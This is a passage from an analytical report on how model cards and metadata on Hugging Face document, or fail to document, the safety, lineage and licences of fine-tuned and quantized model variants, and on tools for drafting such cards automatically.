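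Erfan and colleagues include models without cards in their percentages and count them as blank in every field. The 2022 figure of 17.4 percent for limitations leaves those models out, so Erfan and colleagues' 16.74 percent is better than the comparison suggests. On the other hand, they excluded the many models that hardly anyone downloads. The similarity of the two figures is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed in four years.

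The relevant share depends on what the reader wants to know. A developer who has opened the tutor's card needs the share of cards, while a regulator asking how much of the hub has any documentation of risks needs the share of repositories. Someone interested in what users encounter would weight each model by its downloads. In 2022, the 42.8 percent of repositories with a card accounted for 90.5 percent of downloads.

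### What the searches catch and miss

A keyword search produces false matches when its keywords are ordinary words. Chae and colleagues took their keywords from a list of AI risks by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Their category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons includes every word that starts with "capabilit", so a card that mentions a model's "multilingual capabilities" counts towards it. "Capabilities" is also on their list for information security. These were the two most common categories, with 256 and 288 of the 500 models, but half of the hub's most popular models are unlikely to come with a discussion of weapons. Bias came next, with 183 models, but "bias" is also a type of weight in a neural network, and some cards mention it when they describe the architecture. The full list also includes "environment", "ecosystem", "availability"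 and "synthetic".

A model apparently needed only one keyword to count among the 75.2 percent, so the figure probably overstates how many cards discuss safety. The keyword list also omits "safety", "toxic" and "risk", so a card could describe a careful safety test and still go uncounted. That seems much rarer than a card being counted because of an incidental use of "capabilities".

Searches also miss text because publishers use different names for the same kind of section. A search for "Limitations" will miss a section called "Things this model is bad at". Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in their 100 cards, including 97 for usage information, 52 for evaluation and 38 for training.

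A little arithmetic shows how far such errors can move a result. Let p be the true share of cards with real safety information, c the share of those that the search catches, and f the share of the other cards that it flags by mistake. The measured rate m is then

m = pc + (1 − p)f.

Suppose that 30 percent of cards have safety information. A search that finds all of them but also flags 65 percent of the remaining cards gives 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.65, or about 75 percent. A search that never flags a card by mistake but finds only 40 percent of the real cases gives 0.30 × 0.4, or 12 percent. These detection and false-flag rates are invented, but they show that one hub could produce both the highest and nearly the lowest figure in the table. To find the real rates, someone would have to read a sample of cards and compare the results with the search. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues' hand count allows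 this comparison for training data, where it came within four percentage points of the topic model.

### The fields that nobody filled in

In the AIBOM study, Erfan and colleagues found that none of 97,940 models had content in the fields for intended use, ethical considerations, metrics, explainability, or information about training. If even one in a thousand models had a description of its intended use, they should have found about 98. In 2022, Lang Oreamuno and colleagues found text on intended use in about a fifth of the cards they read. Publishers are very unlikely to have all stopped writing it since, so the zeros must come mostly from the tool.

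The tool's older documentation supports this. Aetheris AI's *AI SBOM Generator API Documentation*, which describes a version from mid-2025, lists 29 fields that the program tries to fill, but intended use and ethical considerations are not among them. A program without a field for intended use will report none, even if the publishers described it in detail. This evidence is not conclusive, because the 2026 study reports some fields that are missing from the older list, such as datasets and tokenizer type, so it must have used a later version or added its own steps.

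Metrics and information about training are on the older list, so their zeros need another explanation. The documentation includes a sample result for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, in which both fields are marked "missing". Yet DeepSeek's card for that model has a long table of benchmark results and a passage on how the company trained it. The sample may be only an illustration, but it fits the pattern that the program extracts information well from labelled data but poorly from prose.

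OWASP, the software security foundation that has since taken over the project, was still improving the tool's field checks and automatic extraction in December 2025, according to its *Evolving AI Transparency* (2025). OWASP's public file list shows that its version still contains files from Aetheris AI, so the old documentation is a reasonable guide to how the tool works. OWASP also tells users that much of the information about models is unstructured.

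Erfan and colleagues concede that the program's extraction logic may affect which fields appear. They checked 100 inventories by hand, but against the program's own score reports. This could reveal scores that were copied incorrectly, but not a paragraph about intended use that the program had missed on the card.

The same doubt applies to another number. Almost every inventory had a model description, but only 211 (0.22 percent) had one that was more than a placeholder. According to Aetheris AI's documentation, the program inserts placeholders when it finds no data. Many popular models' cards begin with a sentence or two about what the model is, so the 0.22 percent probably measures how seldom the program recognised such a sentence and is poor evidence that 99.78 percent of publishers wrote nothing meaningful.

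The program's overall score is no better as a guide to documentation. It gives up to 20 points each for required technical fields, for metadata, and for the model's identity and licence, up to 30 for the documentation proper, and up to 10 for links. Within each category a model gets the share of points that matches the share of fields with content, and the program then deducts a percentage if important fields are missing. With the average shares from the study, the sum before deductions is

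20 × 1.00 + 20 × 0.40 + 20 × 0.82 + 30 × 0.20 + 10 × 0.68 ≈ 57.

The documentation contributes only 6 of these 57 points, while the required fields, such as a serial number that the program itself assigns, contribute 20 for every model. Final scores averaged 54.3 out of 100 and ranged from 46.6 to 68.7. Many of the 269 models that shared the highest score were quantized copies of well-known models. The study rates the average model "moderately complete", which therefore means that its inventory has the technical fields in order but lacks most of the substantive information.

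The figures for datasets and licences are more trustworthy than those for limitations and safety-risk assessment, because publishers can give datasets and licences as metadata labels. The tool looks for some fields by matching patterns in the card's text, which the documentation rates as less reliable than reading labels. Errors in this matching can make the rates too high or too low. In the DeepSeek-R1 sample, the limitation field counts as present although it says only that the model "may have limitations in certain domains".

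### Sections with little in them

That sentence would be true of any model, and human publishers write similar ones. Liang and colleagues found that in 2022, disclaimers such as "not intended for production" appeared in 89.2 percent of the limitations sections among the 100 most downloaded models with cards. About half of those sections also discussed limits of the data or the model. But unlike a warning that the model tends to accept a pupil's wrong answer, a disclaimer does not help the developer of a homework tutor decide which tests to run.

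Safety sections have the same weakness. Chae and colleagues complain that publishers often warn that a model may generate harmful content but don't say how they tested it, what failures they saw, or what kinds of prompts weakened its safeguards. Mamirov and colleagues found that many of the cards in their sample mentioned safety evaluation, bias or limitations, but few gave details. Without those details, a warning that a language model can be harmful probably tells readers nothing new.

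None of these studies counts the cards that report a safety test of the exact model along with the prompts, judge and settings, all of which the tutor's developer needs. The closest figure is the 9.76 percent with a safety-risk assessment. Some of those models must have only a general warning, and the program has presumably missed some proper tests, so the real share could be higher or lower. It is more likely to be lower, because Rao and colleagues found so much copying and so few evaluation sections contained results in 2022.

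### Whether popular models have better cards

On the hypothetical hub described earlier, where 30 percent of variants have degraded safety, a blank is weak evidence of degradation if few variants report a safety test, however selective the publishers are. If 10 percent of variants report a test and all of these are sound, the chance that a variant with a blank is degraded is at most 30 ÷ 90, or 33 percent. If 65 percent report a test, as in Mamirov and colleagues' sample if every mention is generously counted as a report, the maximum rises to 30 ÷ 35, or 86 percent. So if popular models are much better documented than others, a developer has reason to be suspicious of a blank on a popular model but can infer little from the same blank on an obscure one.

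Popular models are more likely to have a card. Nearly all of the top 500 had one in January 2026, compared with 60 percent of all repositories in July 2024. Datasets follow the same pattern. The 30.9 percent that had a card with content in 2023 accounted for 95.0 percent of downloads.

The evidence that popular models have fuller cards is less clear. Liang and colleagues found that in 2022, 39.0 percent of the cards for the 100 most downloaded models covered limitations, compared with 17.4 percent of all cards, and 47.0 percent covered evaluation, compared with 15.4 percent. They averaged 521 words, against 191 overall. The contrast was sharper for datasets. Yang and colleagues report that 86.0 percent of the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets had all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9 percent for datasets with no downloads. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues compared the more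 and less downloaded halves of their sample of model cards and found differences in several sections, most of them moderate.

In 2022, however, this advantage was mostly limited to the 100 most popular models, 39 of which had cards that covered limitations. In the top 1,000 as a whole, 221 cards did (22.1 percent), which leaves 182 among the other 900, or about 20 percent. That is barely more than the 17.4 percent for all cards, although even the model in 500th place was very popular by the hub's standards.

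Within the top 500 models of 2026, Chae and colleagues found no relation between a model's total downloads and the number of safety and governance keywords in its documentation. They tried several kinds of curve, and none explained even 1 percent of the variation (R² < 0.01). DeepSeek, Mistral and OpenAI's gpt-oss models were all widely used, and they appeared among both the sparsely and the extensively documented models.

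These findings are compatible. The top 500 are less than 0.02 percent of the models on the hub, and a relation that holds between famous and unknown models can disappear among the famous ones. Chae and colleagues' measure is also noisy. If much of the variation in keyword counts comes from words like "capabilities", it will hide any weak relation. The top of the hub may also have changed since 2022. Still, the result roughly rules out using download figures to guess which of two popular models has the better card.

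Who published the model is a better guide. Chae and colleagues found that cards from the same developer resembled one another, with many safety keywords in those from Meta and Google and few in those for Alibaba's Qwen models. In 2022, 67.0 percent of the top 100 cards had a section on how to cite the model, compared with 14.4 percent overall, which suggests that many came from research groups. Researchers are used to writing about limitations because reviewers expect it. So the best-documented models of 2022 may have had good cards because of where they came from, and popularity may have had little to do with it. (Good cards could also attract downloads, which Liang and colleagues tested in a small experiment.)

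The AIBOM study found a similar pattern. Of the 8,589 models with both a link to a paper and a named dataset, 49.0 percent also had some information on technical limitations and 22.9 percent had a safety-risk assessment. Of the 54,769 models with neither a paper link nor a named dataset, only 7.2 percent and 4.9 percent did. Licences were an exception. Among models with a paper and a dataset, 83.6 percent of those without a licence documented limitations, compared with 37.0 percent of those with one. Careful publishers would be unlikely to omit a licence, so a few prolific publishers using a standard model card may account for much of the unlicensed group, though the study does not report whether this is the case.

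A developer can quickly check for a paper or dataset as a sign of what else to expect. If the page for the 4-bit tutor has no paper, dataset or licence, it is like 18,667 others in the study, and the program found nothing about limitations for 97 percent of those.

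## How documentation shrinks from base model to variant

The page for the homework tutor's 4-bit file may be almost empty even if the laboratory that trained the original chat model published a long, careful model card. Two other publishers worked on the model later, and each decided how much to document. Laufer and colleagues measured how documentation usually changes as a model passes from one publisher to the next.

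The study reconstructed the lineages of its 1.86 million models by following the tags that the hub adds when a publisher names a parent in the metadata. Some of the family trees are nearly 40 generations deep. The study also downloaded the 1,247,149 available model cards.

Where a parent and its child both had a card, the child's was about 5,000 characters shorter on average and roughly half as long, which implies averages of about 10,000 characters for parents and 5,000 for children. The median card on the hub has 2,073 characters, or about 238 words. The parents' average counts each parent once for every child it has, so a chat model with 500 fine-tunes counts 500 times. It therefore mostly describes popular base models, whose publishers often employ people to write documentation. Most people who make variants probably start from an empty file or from whatever their software writes, so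 a shorter card doesn't mean that anyone deleted part of the parent's.

Software writes much of the documentation for model variants. About 30 percent of derivative models have cards that contain the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". Laufer and colleagues found these words on the cards of fine-tunes and adapters but not on those of merges or quantized models, which suggests that training tools add them.

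### Length and content

A character count can't show whether the missing text mattered. If a fine-tuned model's card links to its parent's card, it doesn't have to repeat details such as the number of layers. An assessor needs it to explain what changed, including the new data, the fine-tuning method and any tests run afterwards. Three sentences about these would be more useful than a complete copy of the parent's card.

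Generated cards often lack this information. For example, the Hugging Face card for *Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct-classifier* describes the model as fine-tuned "on an unknown dataset" and lists its accuracy (93.08 percent), learning rate, batch size and random seed. The sections for the model's description, intended uses, limitations and data all contain the words "More information needed", so readers can't tell from the card what the model classifies.

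Generated text can also make a card longer. The card for *Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct-SFT-D_chosen-pref-mix3*, another fine-tune on Hugging Face, is 5.18 kilobytes, while Alibaba's official card for *Qwen3-1.7B-Base* is 2.94 kilobytes. The longer card arrived in the same upload as the model's files, so it is probably a mostly unfilled template. Such templates raise the average length of child models' cards, so the drop of 5,000 characters may understate how much information is lost.

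Automatically generated model cards aren't always empty. One on Hugging Face has the "automatically generated" notice and no developer's name, but its publisher added test results from before and after fine-tuning. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell from 45.1 to 43.6 percent. Assessors want this kind of comparison, although this one measures ability rather than safety.

### Parents that the metadata does not name

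Naming a parent is optional, and nobody checks the entry. *modelDNA* (2026), which presents a tool for verifying a model's lineage from its weights, cites an earlier finding that more than 60 percent of models on the hub have no documented parent. Some of these models have no parent because they were trained from scratch, but the metadata can't show how many.

These gaps affect the comparison of card lengths. Laufer and colleagues report that models in family trees almost always have a card, while models outside them often do not. This pattern is nearly guaranteed because publishers normally name a model's parent in the card's header. Someone who uploads a variant without a card has usually not declared a parent either, so the comparison leaves out many of the worst-documented variants.

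A model's configuration file or the free text of its card may also name its parent, the model that training started from. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) combined the header with the configuration file. Some publishers had named the parent only in the header and others only in the configuration file. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested the free text of the cards, with the headers removed, on 2,055 cases with a known parent. A simple search for model names found the correct parent in 54.3 percent of them. In the remaining cases, a reader without the header probably could not identify the parent either, unless the text described it in a way the search missed.

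Even when a variant's documentation names a parent model, it may name the wrong one. The Hugging Face card for *Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct-bnb* describes the model as a fine-tuned version of itself. *modelDNA* describes a more serious case, Reflection-70B, which was marketed in September 2024 as a breakthrough fine-tune. People compared its weights with those of other models and found that the claims did not hold up.

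### Licences that lose their restrictions

Laufer and colleagues could compare the licences of parent and child models in 320,065 cases. The licence changed in 14.98 percent of them, or about 48,000. To test whether the changes had a direction, they ordered the 20 most common licences so that as many changes as possible went from an earlier licence to a later one. If licences changed at random, even the best ordering would fit only about half of the changes. Theirs fits 84 percent. Most of the licences near the start restrict what people may do with a model, as Google's Gemma licence and Meta's Llama licences do, and most of those near the end do not. When the Gemma licence changed, it most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT, which are both short and permissive.

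Restrictions on use are also safety information. Google's terms for Gemma prohibit sexually explicit uses such as sexual chatbots, and they require anyone who distributes a modified Gemma to include the agreement. If a Gemma fine-tune lists only "Apache 2.0" as its license, a developer won't learn about these restrictions from it and may break terms that still apply.

Featherless' *llama 3.2 1b code instruct* (2025), a model-hosting company's listing for a Llama fine-tune, gives the licence as Apache 2.0 and the parent as Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. But a custom commercial agreement governs the Llama 3.2 models, as NVIDIA notes in its documentation for them.

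Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement. Software defaults may explain part of the drift. *Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct-bnb-4bit_alpaca*, on Hugging Face, also has an Apache label, on a card of only 598 bytes. Its publisher uploaded it with a training tool called Unsloth, which may have filled in the licence without anyone choosing it.

Licence terms also get lost between datasets and models. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) found that only 3.9 percent of share-alike datasets, whose licences require derived works to keep the same terms, led to a model with a share-alike licence. Where the terms were permissive, 82.8 percent of models kept them.

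Some usage restrictions are already missing from the base model's documentation. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, but Chae and colleagues found no reference to it in the models' cards or licences, so a fine-tuner who copied a Qwen model's whole card would still not pass the policy on. Only 106 of the 500 popular models they examined came with any acceptable use policy.

### A census of small fine-tunes

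Han and Takahashi examined the content of variants' cards. Using a snapshot from 7 January 2026, they chose four frequently modified base models with 1 to 2 billion parameters: Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, Google's Gemma-3-1B and a small DeepSeek-R1 model. They collected 2,688 fine-tunes and adapters whose metadata named one of these as the parent. A keyword filter kept 1,298 cards with terms related to fine-tuning and safety, such as "lora" and "refusal". A language model then answered four yes-or-no questions about each remaining card.

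| Does the card document... | Yes | Share of all 2,688 | Share of the 1,298 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| the task of the fine-tuning? | 1,067 | 39.7% | 82.2% |
| the method? | 1,060 | 39.4% | 81.7% |
| the training dataset? | 362 | 13.5% | 27.9% |
| safety-related aims or measures? | 147 | 5.5% | 11.3% |

Only 65 model cards received a "yes" on four questions. Publishers usually explained what a model was for and how they made it, but seldom described its training data.

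The true number of cards that name a dataset could be well above 362, because the filter discarded all cards without its keywords before the judge scored them. The judge was also a fairly weak model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Han and Takahashi read the highest-scoring cards themselves, which could reveal cards that the judge had wrongly credited with naming a dataset, but not those it had wrongly scored low.

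The 147 cards counted for safety probably include some that advertise missing safeguards, because the question covers any safety-related aim. When the researchers described their selected variants, they recorded a safety note even for models whose publishers had deliberately removed refusals. The number of cards with an actual safety test must therefore be smaller than 147.

Variants of larger models had documented datasets more often, but the same was not true of safety information. Of 3,353 variants of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, 24.3 percent had a card that documented the dataset and 9.7 percent had a card that covered safety. Of 132 variants of Qwen3.5-27B, which is the same size as the homework tutor, the judge found a documented dataset for 57 (43.2 percent) and safety information for 12 (9.1 percent).

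### Safety of the selected variants

Han and Takahashi tested eleven small fine-tunes and adapters from the better-documented cards, deliberately including some cards with a safety note and some without. They used five collections of harmful prompts and had three language models judge by vote whether each answer complied. The safety score is the percentage of attacks that failed, averaged over the five collections. Meta's chat model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, scored 55.8 and Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B scored 64.0. The researchers later applied their own safety patch, but the figures below are for the variants as published.

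| Variant | Purpose | Safety note on card | Safety score compared with the chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama** | | | |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Safe conversation | Yes | −14.2 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | Calling software functions | No | −5.7 |
| code-instruct | Writing code | No | −3.1 |
| CyberXP_Agent | Assessing cyber threats | Yes | −2.0 |
| Abliterated | Removing refusals | Yes | −1.9 |
| APIGen-FC | Calling software functions | Yes | −1.1 |
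| Vikhr-Instruct | Following instructions | No | +6.2 |
| **Qwen** | | | |
| Sushi-Coder | Competitive programming | No | −13.5 |
| hh_harmful | Training on harmful data | No | −2.7 |
| DynaGuard | Checking other models' output | Yes | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Using tools | Yes | +18.5 |

Small differences in the last column mean little. A model whose publisher set out to remove its refusals should have lost more than 1.9 points. The drop may have been small because every model received the same instructions to refuse unsafe requests. The judges were also unreliable. When Han and Takahashi checked the judges' votes on 275,966 answers from patched models, all three judges agreed on only 22.4 percent.

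A safety note was a poor guide to how many points a variant lost. Five of the six variants with a note lost 3.7 points on average, the same as the five variants without one. The sixth, Qwen3-1.7B-FC, gained enough to bring the average loss for variants with a note close to zero, but its score for accepting innocent requests fell by almost 30 points.

The worst result in the table, from Aegis-SFT-DPO, shows why the parent's identity matters. Aegis-SFT-DPO is supposed to be a safety model, but it scored 14 points below Meta's chat model. According to its card, reproduced in *Llama 3.2 1B Aegis SFT DPO*, the publisher trained it on 500 examples, starting from the plain Llama-3.2-1B, which lacked the chat model's safety training. The plain model scored 17.5 points below the chat model, so the publisher's training improved safety by about 3 points. Code-instruct also descends from the plain model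 and, measured against it, gained 14 points.

The weights support this account. In the layer that Han and Takahashi measured, the plain model, Aegis and code-instruct all differ from the chat model by 18.3 percent, while the other five Llama variants differ by 0.9 to 3.8 percent. The reported average loss of 4.9 points for the Llama group includes the plain model itself. Without the plain model, Aegis and code-instruct, the average drops to 0.9 points. A reader who knew only that Aegis was "a Llama 3.2 fine-tune" would have concluded that its safety training had backfired.

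Han and Takahashi caution that their selection is not a random sample, so none of these averages describes variants in general.

### Influences that are not parents

The metadata has no dedicated place to record a distilled model's teacher. It also has none for another model that wrote some of a variant's training text or graded its answers during training. Chae and colleagues call this the "hidden heritage problem". They observe that publishers rarely disclose such influences in any standard form, so a developer can't tell whether a model's way of refusing requests comes from its base model or from somewhere else.

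Suppose the person who fine-tuned the homework tutor used a large commercial model to write all the tutoring dialogues. The way the tutor responds to a pupil who mentions self-harm might then come mainly from that commercial model. But the metadata names only the laboratory's chat model, so a developer trying to understand the tutor's response would study the wrong model.

Developers can disclose how a variant was made in only a few lines of free text. The Hugging Face card for *Qwen3 1.7B Base OPD*, a model distilled for mathematics, lists the student (Qwen3-1.7B-Base), the teacher (a modified Qwen3-4B) and the set of mathematics problems used in training, so an assessor can look up all three.

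### Three generations of one family

Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B-Base is the first generation. Its card, which the hosting company FriendliAI reproduces, gives technical details such as the number of layers and some information on training data, and refers readers elsewhere for benchmark results. A summary in Featherless' *unsloth/Qwen3-1.7B-Base* (2025) mentions 36 trillion tokens (pieces of text) in 119 languages, including code, books and synthetic data, but does not identify the model that generated the synthetic data.

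Alibaba then trained this model further to produce Qwen3-1.7B, the chat model in the safety tests. The card's header names the parent model and an Apache 2.0 licence. Han and Takahashi recorded no training dataset or safety note for it, so the card omits the data behind the model's refusals, which an assessor would most want to know about. Both cards come from the same large company, not from a hobbyist.

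Other people made the third generation. One of them changed the chat template, the text format that marks who is speaking, to switch off the model's step-by-step reasoning. The model's Hugging Face page has a short note on the change followed by a pasted copy of Alibaba's entire card, so the new card is longer than its parent's. But the hub reads metadata only at the top of the file, and Alibaba's header now sits below the note as ordinary text. As a result, the page displays a warning about missing metadata, and the hub's software has no parent to record. The header wouldn't have helped much even at the top, because it names Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the new model's grandparent.

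Sushi-Coder is another variant of Qwen3-1.7B. According to Featherless' *Qwen3 1.7B Sushi Coder* (2026), the user bigatuna published it on 2 January 2026 for competitive programming, under the same Apache licence. Its documentation is in some ways better than the base model's, since it identifies the task, the method and two datasets. One dataset consists of programming problems. The other, listed on the same page, has 250 examples and a name that starts with "claude-4.5-opus-high-reasoning", so Anthropic's Claude probably wrote them. The dataset's name is the only sign of this second influence, and a search for the variant's base models would return only Qwen.

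Sushi-Coder's model card has no safety note. In Han and Takahashi's tests, the model scored 13.5 points lower than its parent on harmful requests and 15.8 points lower on requests for help with cyberattacks. It also accepted fewer harmless requests.

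## The case for voluntary templates and writing tools

One way to close gaps like Sushi-Coder's missing safety note is to make documentation easier to write but keep it voluntary. Hugging Face takes this approach, on the grounds that documentation "can only benefit future users".

The best argument for this policy is that publishers know things about their models that nobody else can find out. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 developers' release reports with 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. The outsiders covered bias and harmful content more broadly and rigorously, but only the developers could report authoritatively on matters such as where the data came from. If a publisher resents a compulsory form and enters "various public sources" under training data, an outsider usually can't correct it. A willing publisher will probably write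 something more useful.

Models also differ in what their cards should cover. The homework tutor's card needs a statement about child safety, which would be irrelevant for a model that forecasts electricity demand. Chae and colleagues argue that self-regulation lets developers "calibrate governance mechanisms to varying levels of risk", whereas uniform rules could be too broad. They acknowledge that compulsory nutrition labels and privacy notices have often failed to inform consumers, but expect model cards to work better because their readers have more technical knowledge.

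Mandatory documentation would also create work for the people who share models. In October 2022, Liang and colleagues counted 20,455 accounts behind the hub's 74,970 models, an average of fewer than four models each. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *MetaGAI* that open models increasingly come from a long tail of contributors who often can't document their work as rigorously as large laboratories do. Most of these contributors earn nothing from an upload. If each card took a day's work, some would stop sharing, though no one knows how many, and the tutor's developer would lose the model as well as its documentation.

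Chae and colleagues only partly support the voluntary approach. After surveying 500 popular models, they concluded that disclosure depends on developers' arbitrary choices, and they want mechanisms that "enforce baseline disclosure requirements".

### What the templates contain

Hugging Face's *Model Card Guidebook* introduced an updated template and a writing tool in 2022. The current template starts with a one- or two-sentence summary of the model. The main sections cover the model's developers, licence and parent model; its uses, including those to avoid; its biases, risks and limitations; its training; and its evaluation.

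Hugging Face's instructions are helpful in places. They distinguish between a bias (stereotypes, or worse results for some groups), a risk (a problem the model might cause in society) and a limitation (a likely failure that users can do something about). Hugging Face also recommends reporting test results separately for different groups, but acknowledges that publishers mostly report overall scores.

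The template is less suitable for variants. It has an optional line for the parent model's name, but no field for what changed or how the variant compares with the parent. Someone who quantizes a model could fill in every section by describing the original, without saying whether the 4-bit copy still refuses the same requests.

The writing tool lets people complete the template without programming. The eight respondents in Hugging Face's *User Studies* ranked uses, limitations and risks as the hardest sections to write, so the tool suggests text for the section on bias, risks and limitations. Hugging Face drew these suggestions from existing cards, favouring text that appeared often in the cards of much-downloaded models of the same type. The suggestions help beginners start writing, but a warning general enough for every language model can't describe a particular model's flaws. The suggestions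 may also encourage the copying that Rao and colleagues found in nearly all risk sections. The tool also seems to get little maintenance. In September 2025, a file list on Hugging Face showed that several of its program files had not changed for almost three years.

Chae and colleagues' proposed safety card is closer to what an assessor needs. It is a form of several pages, mostly tick boxes and short fields, for open models that other people will modify and redistribute. The last column of this table shows the card applied to the homework tutor.

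| Part of the safety card | What the publisher records | What the maker of the 4-bit tutor could enter without new tests |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and deployment | Version, type, size, access to tools, intended and discouraged uses | Nearly everything, mostly from the earlier cards |
| Heritage | Base model and exact version; any merging; other models that wrote training data, acted as teachers or graded answers | The fine-tune's name and version; other influences only if the fine-tuner disclosed them |
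| Alignment provenance | Stages of safety training, and whether people or AI models gave the feedback; deliberate attempts to provoke failures | Only what the laboratory and the fine-tuner disclosed |
| Tested misuse conditions | Behaviour under direct harmful requests, rewording, role-play, pressure over several turns and jailbreaks; boxes for self-harm, child safety and medical advice | "Not tested" |
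| Limitations and gaps | Specific failures, and anything the publisher hasn't tested | No safety test since quantization |
| Notice for derivatives | A warning that the results apply only to this release | The standard warning |

Even the sparse entries in the last column would help. If the publisher is honest, the developer can infer from "Not tested" that no bad result has been left out. The heritage part, unlike Hugging Face's metadata, has room to list the commercial model that may have written the tutoring dialogues. Under the form's rules, publishers of variants may refer to the base model's safety card but not copy it verbatim, and they must rerun the safety tests after significant changes.

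But the form was not designed with quantization in mind. The lineage fields cover merging, further pretraining and architecture changes, but not rounding the weights. The test fields cover the number of prompts, the judge and the date, but not the temperature or the number of runs, which made a large difference in Fraser and colleagues' experiments. Chae and colleagues make numerical benchmark results optional because they consider provenance more important. That ranking is questionable for variants, because the effect of quantization in Kaya's experiments depended on the exact pattern of rounding, which even a complete record of a model's lineage would not have predicted.

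A publisher can also tick "Refuses suicide method requests" after trying one prompt, or none. Chae and colleagues concede that publishers may disclose selectively or use a form to look safer than they are, but argue that this is harder to keep up when the card, the use policy and the licence all have to agree. Requiring agreement would expose contradictions, but not a false tick that nothing else contradicts.

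### The cost of a good card

Liang and colleagues measured how long it takes to write a model card as part of an experiment on whether better cards attract more downloads. A Hugging Face employee with a background in AI research wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. Each card took 40 minutes on average and was about 597 words long, three times the hub's average.

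At 40 minutes per card, writing new cards for all 97,940 models in Erfan and colleagues' study would take about 65,000 hours, or 33 people working full time for a year. Writing one card for a fine-tune takes little time compared with assembling a dataset and training the model, but someone who quantizes 1,000 models would need about four months of full-time work to write all the cards.

The 40 minutes presumably covered only the writing. If nobody has tested a variant's safety, the publisher must also find a set of prompts, run them several times and judge the answers. Some people dislike even the writing. In the user study comments reproduced in Hugging Face's *Appendix*, one respondent called good cards "time consuming to create". Another, asked what they disliked about model cards, answered "writing them lol bless you".

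### Drafting cards with a language model

Language models can take over much of the work of documenting models. Earlier tools compiled model cards from records kept by training software or, like DocML, prompted data scientists to document their models while programming. *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (2024) presented CardGen, which retrieves relevant passages from a model's paper and repository and uses a language model to turn them into answers for each part of the card.

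Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, tested a simpler method called MCGenie on 48 popular models. They removed the existing card from each repository, along with the weights and other large binary files, and shortened long files such as vocabulary lists. They added the model's paper if there was one. Then they gave the resulting files to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a template of eleven sections. They instructed Gemini to use only these files, cite a source for every piece of information, and write "Insufficient information" wherever the files did not contain the answer.

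Gemini 2.5 Pro itself and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 then checked each section of the resulting cards against the files, and OpenAI's GPT-5 settled disagreements. They found no errors in 26 of the 48 cards. The other 22 had one to three faulty sections each, usually one. About 60 percent of the errors were mismatches with the cited source, such as a wrong dataset size or learning rate. Another 23 percent were claims the files didn't support, such as guesses about which data the developers had used. The rest were citations that the checkers could not confirm, half of them because the researchers had removed or shortened files before the check. Some mistakes came from the sources. For example, the paper for the language model BLOOM gives a vocabulary of 250,680 entries, while its configuration file gives 250,880.

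Fewer than 2 percent of the sections were wrong. However, many sections read "Insufficient information", which can hardly be wrong. MCGenie left the training datasets section empty in 17 cards, compared with 3 of the human-written originals, and the caveats section empty in 12, compared with 3. Toma and colleagues also did not check by hand whether the errors their jury reported were real.

The method depends heavily on having the model's paper. When the researchers withheld the papers for the 26 of 48 models that had one, MCGenie produced no ethical considerations for 18 of them and no recommendations for 20. Most variants have no paper of their own, and the test included no known variants, only base models with long, detailed cards. Results would probably be much worse for the 4-bit tutor, whose repository may hold little besides the weights.

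Zhang and colleagues divided the work among several language models. One reads the paper, the code documentation and the Hugging Face page in chunks, and scores each chunk's relevance to the card's fields from 0 to 4. Three small models write separate drafts from the relevant chunks. A larger model then checks the drafts against the sources, removes misattributed claims and merges the rest. The researchers used this process to make reference cards for 2,541 models and datasets, then had ten language models write cards from the papers alone.

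Zhang and colleagues measured completeness as the share of fields filled in on the reference card that were also filled in on the new one. Average completeness across the ten models was above 0.7 for model details and performance metrics but below 0.5 for ethical considerations. They attribute the low score mainly to a lack of source material. The three drafts in their process were also very similar on this topic, mostly because there was so little to write about.

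The language models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier. Current models should copy numbers more reliably, but no model can extract a safety result that is missing from the files.

### Words without new evidence

This leads to the main objection to automatic drafting, which is that it produces more text without any new evidence. Suppose F is everything in a model's files and paper, and C is a card that a program drafts from F alone. Then

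P(degraded safety | F and C) = P(degraded safety | F).

Most developers have not read the files closely, so an accurate draft of the card can save them hours, for example by finding the name of a dataset in the appendix of a long paper. Someone who has already read the files closely learns nothing more from the card.

An inaccurate draft can make a model look more carefully tested than it was. Toma and colleagues also built MCTidy, a program that moves an existing card into a standard template and is instructed to add nothing. On the same 48 models, it kept a median of 93.8 percent of the information but added or misread something in 147 of 1,440 sections. Ethical considerations was one of the two worst sections, with problems in 15 cards. In ten cards, MCTidy pasted in the template's description of what belonged there. For DeepSeek-V2-Chat, it added broad claims about safety practices, which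 a reader would naturally attribute to DeepSeek.

Even harmless filler can make reports of safety tests uninformative. On the hypothetical hub where 30 percent of variants had degraded safety, a variant with a reported test had about an 8 percent chance of being degraded, because publishers of sound variants reported tests more often. If a drafting program added a fluent paragraph about safety to every card, and readers could not tell these paragraphs from reports of real tests, the chance would return to 30 percent for every variant.

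Instructions like MCGenie's reduce this problem because writing "Insufficient information" keeps the gap visible and a citation lets readers check a claim. Zhang and colleagues recommend treating generated cards as preliminary drafts that a person must review. A fine-tuner who has saved half an hour on the rest of the card might also use the review to add a failure they have noticed in daily use, which would be new evidence that no program could have found in the files.

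### Why publishers leave out risks

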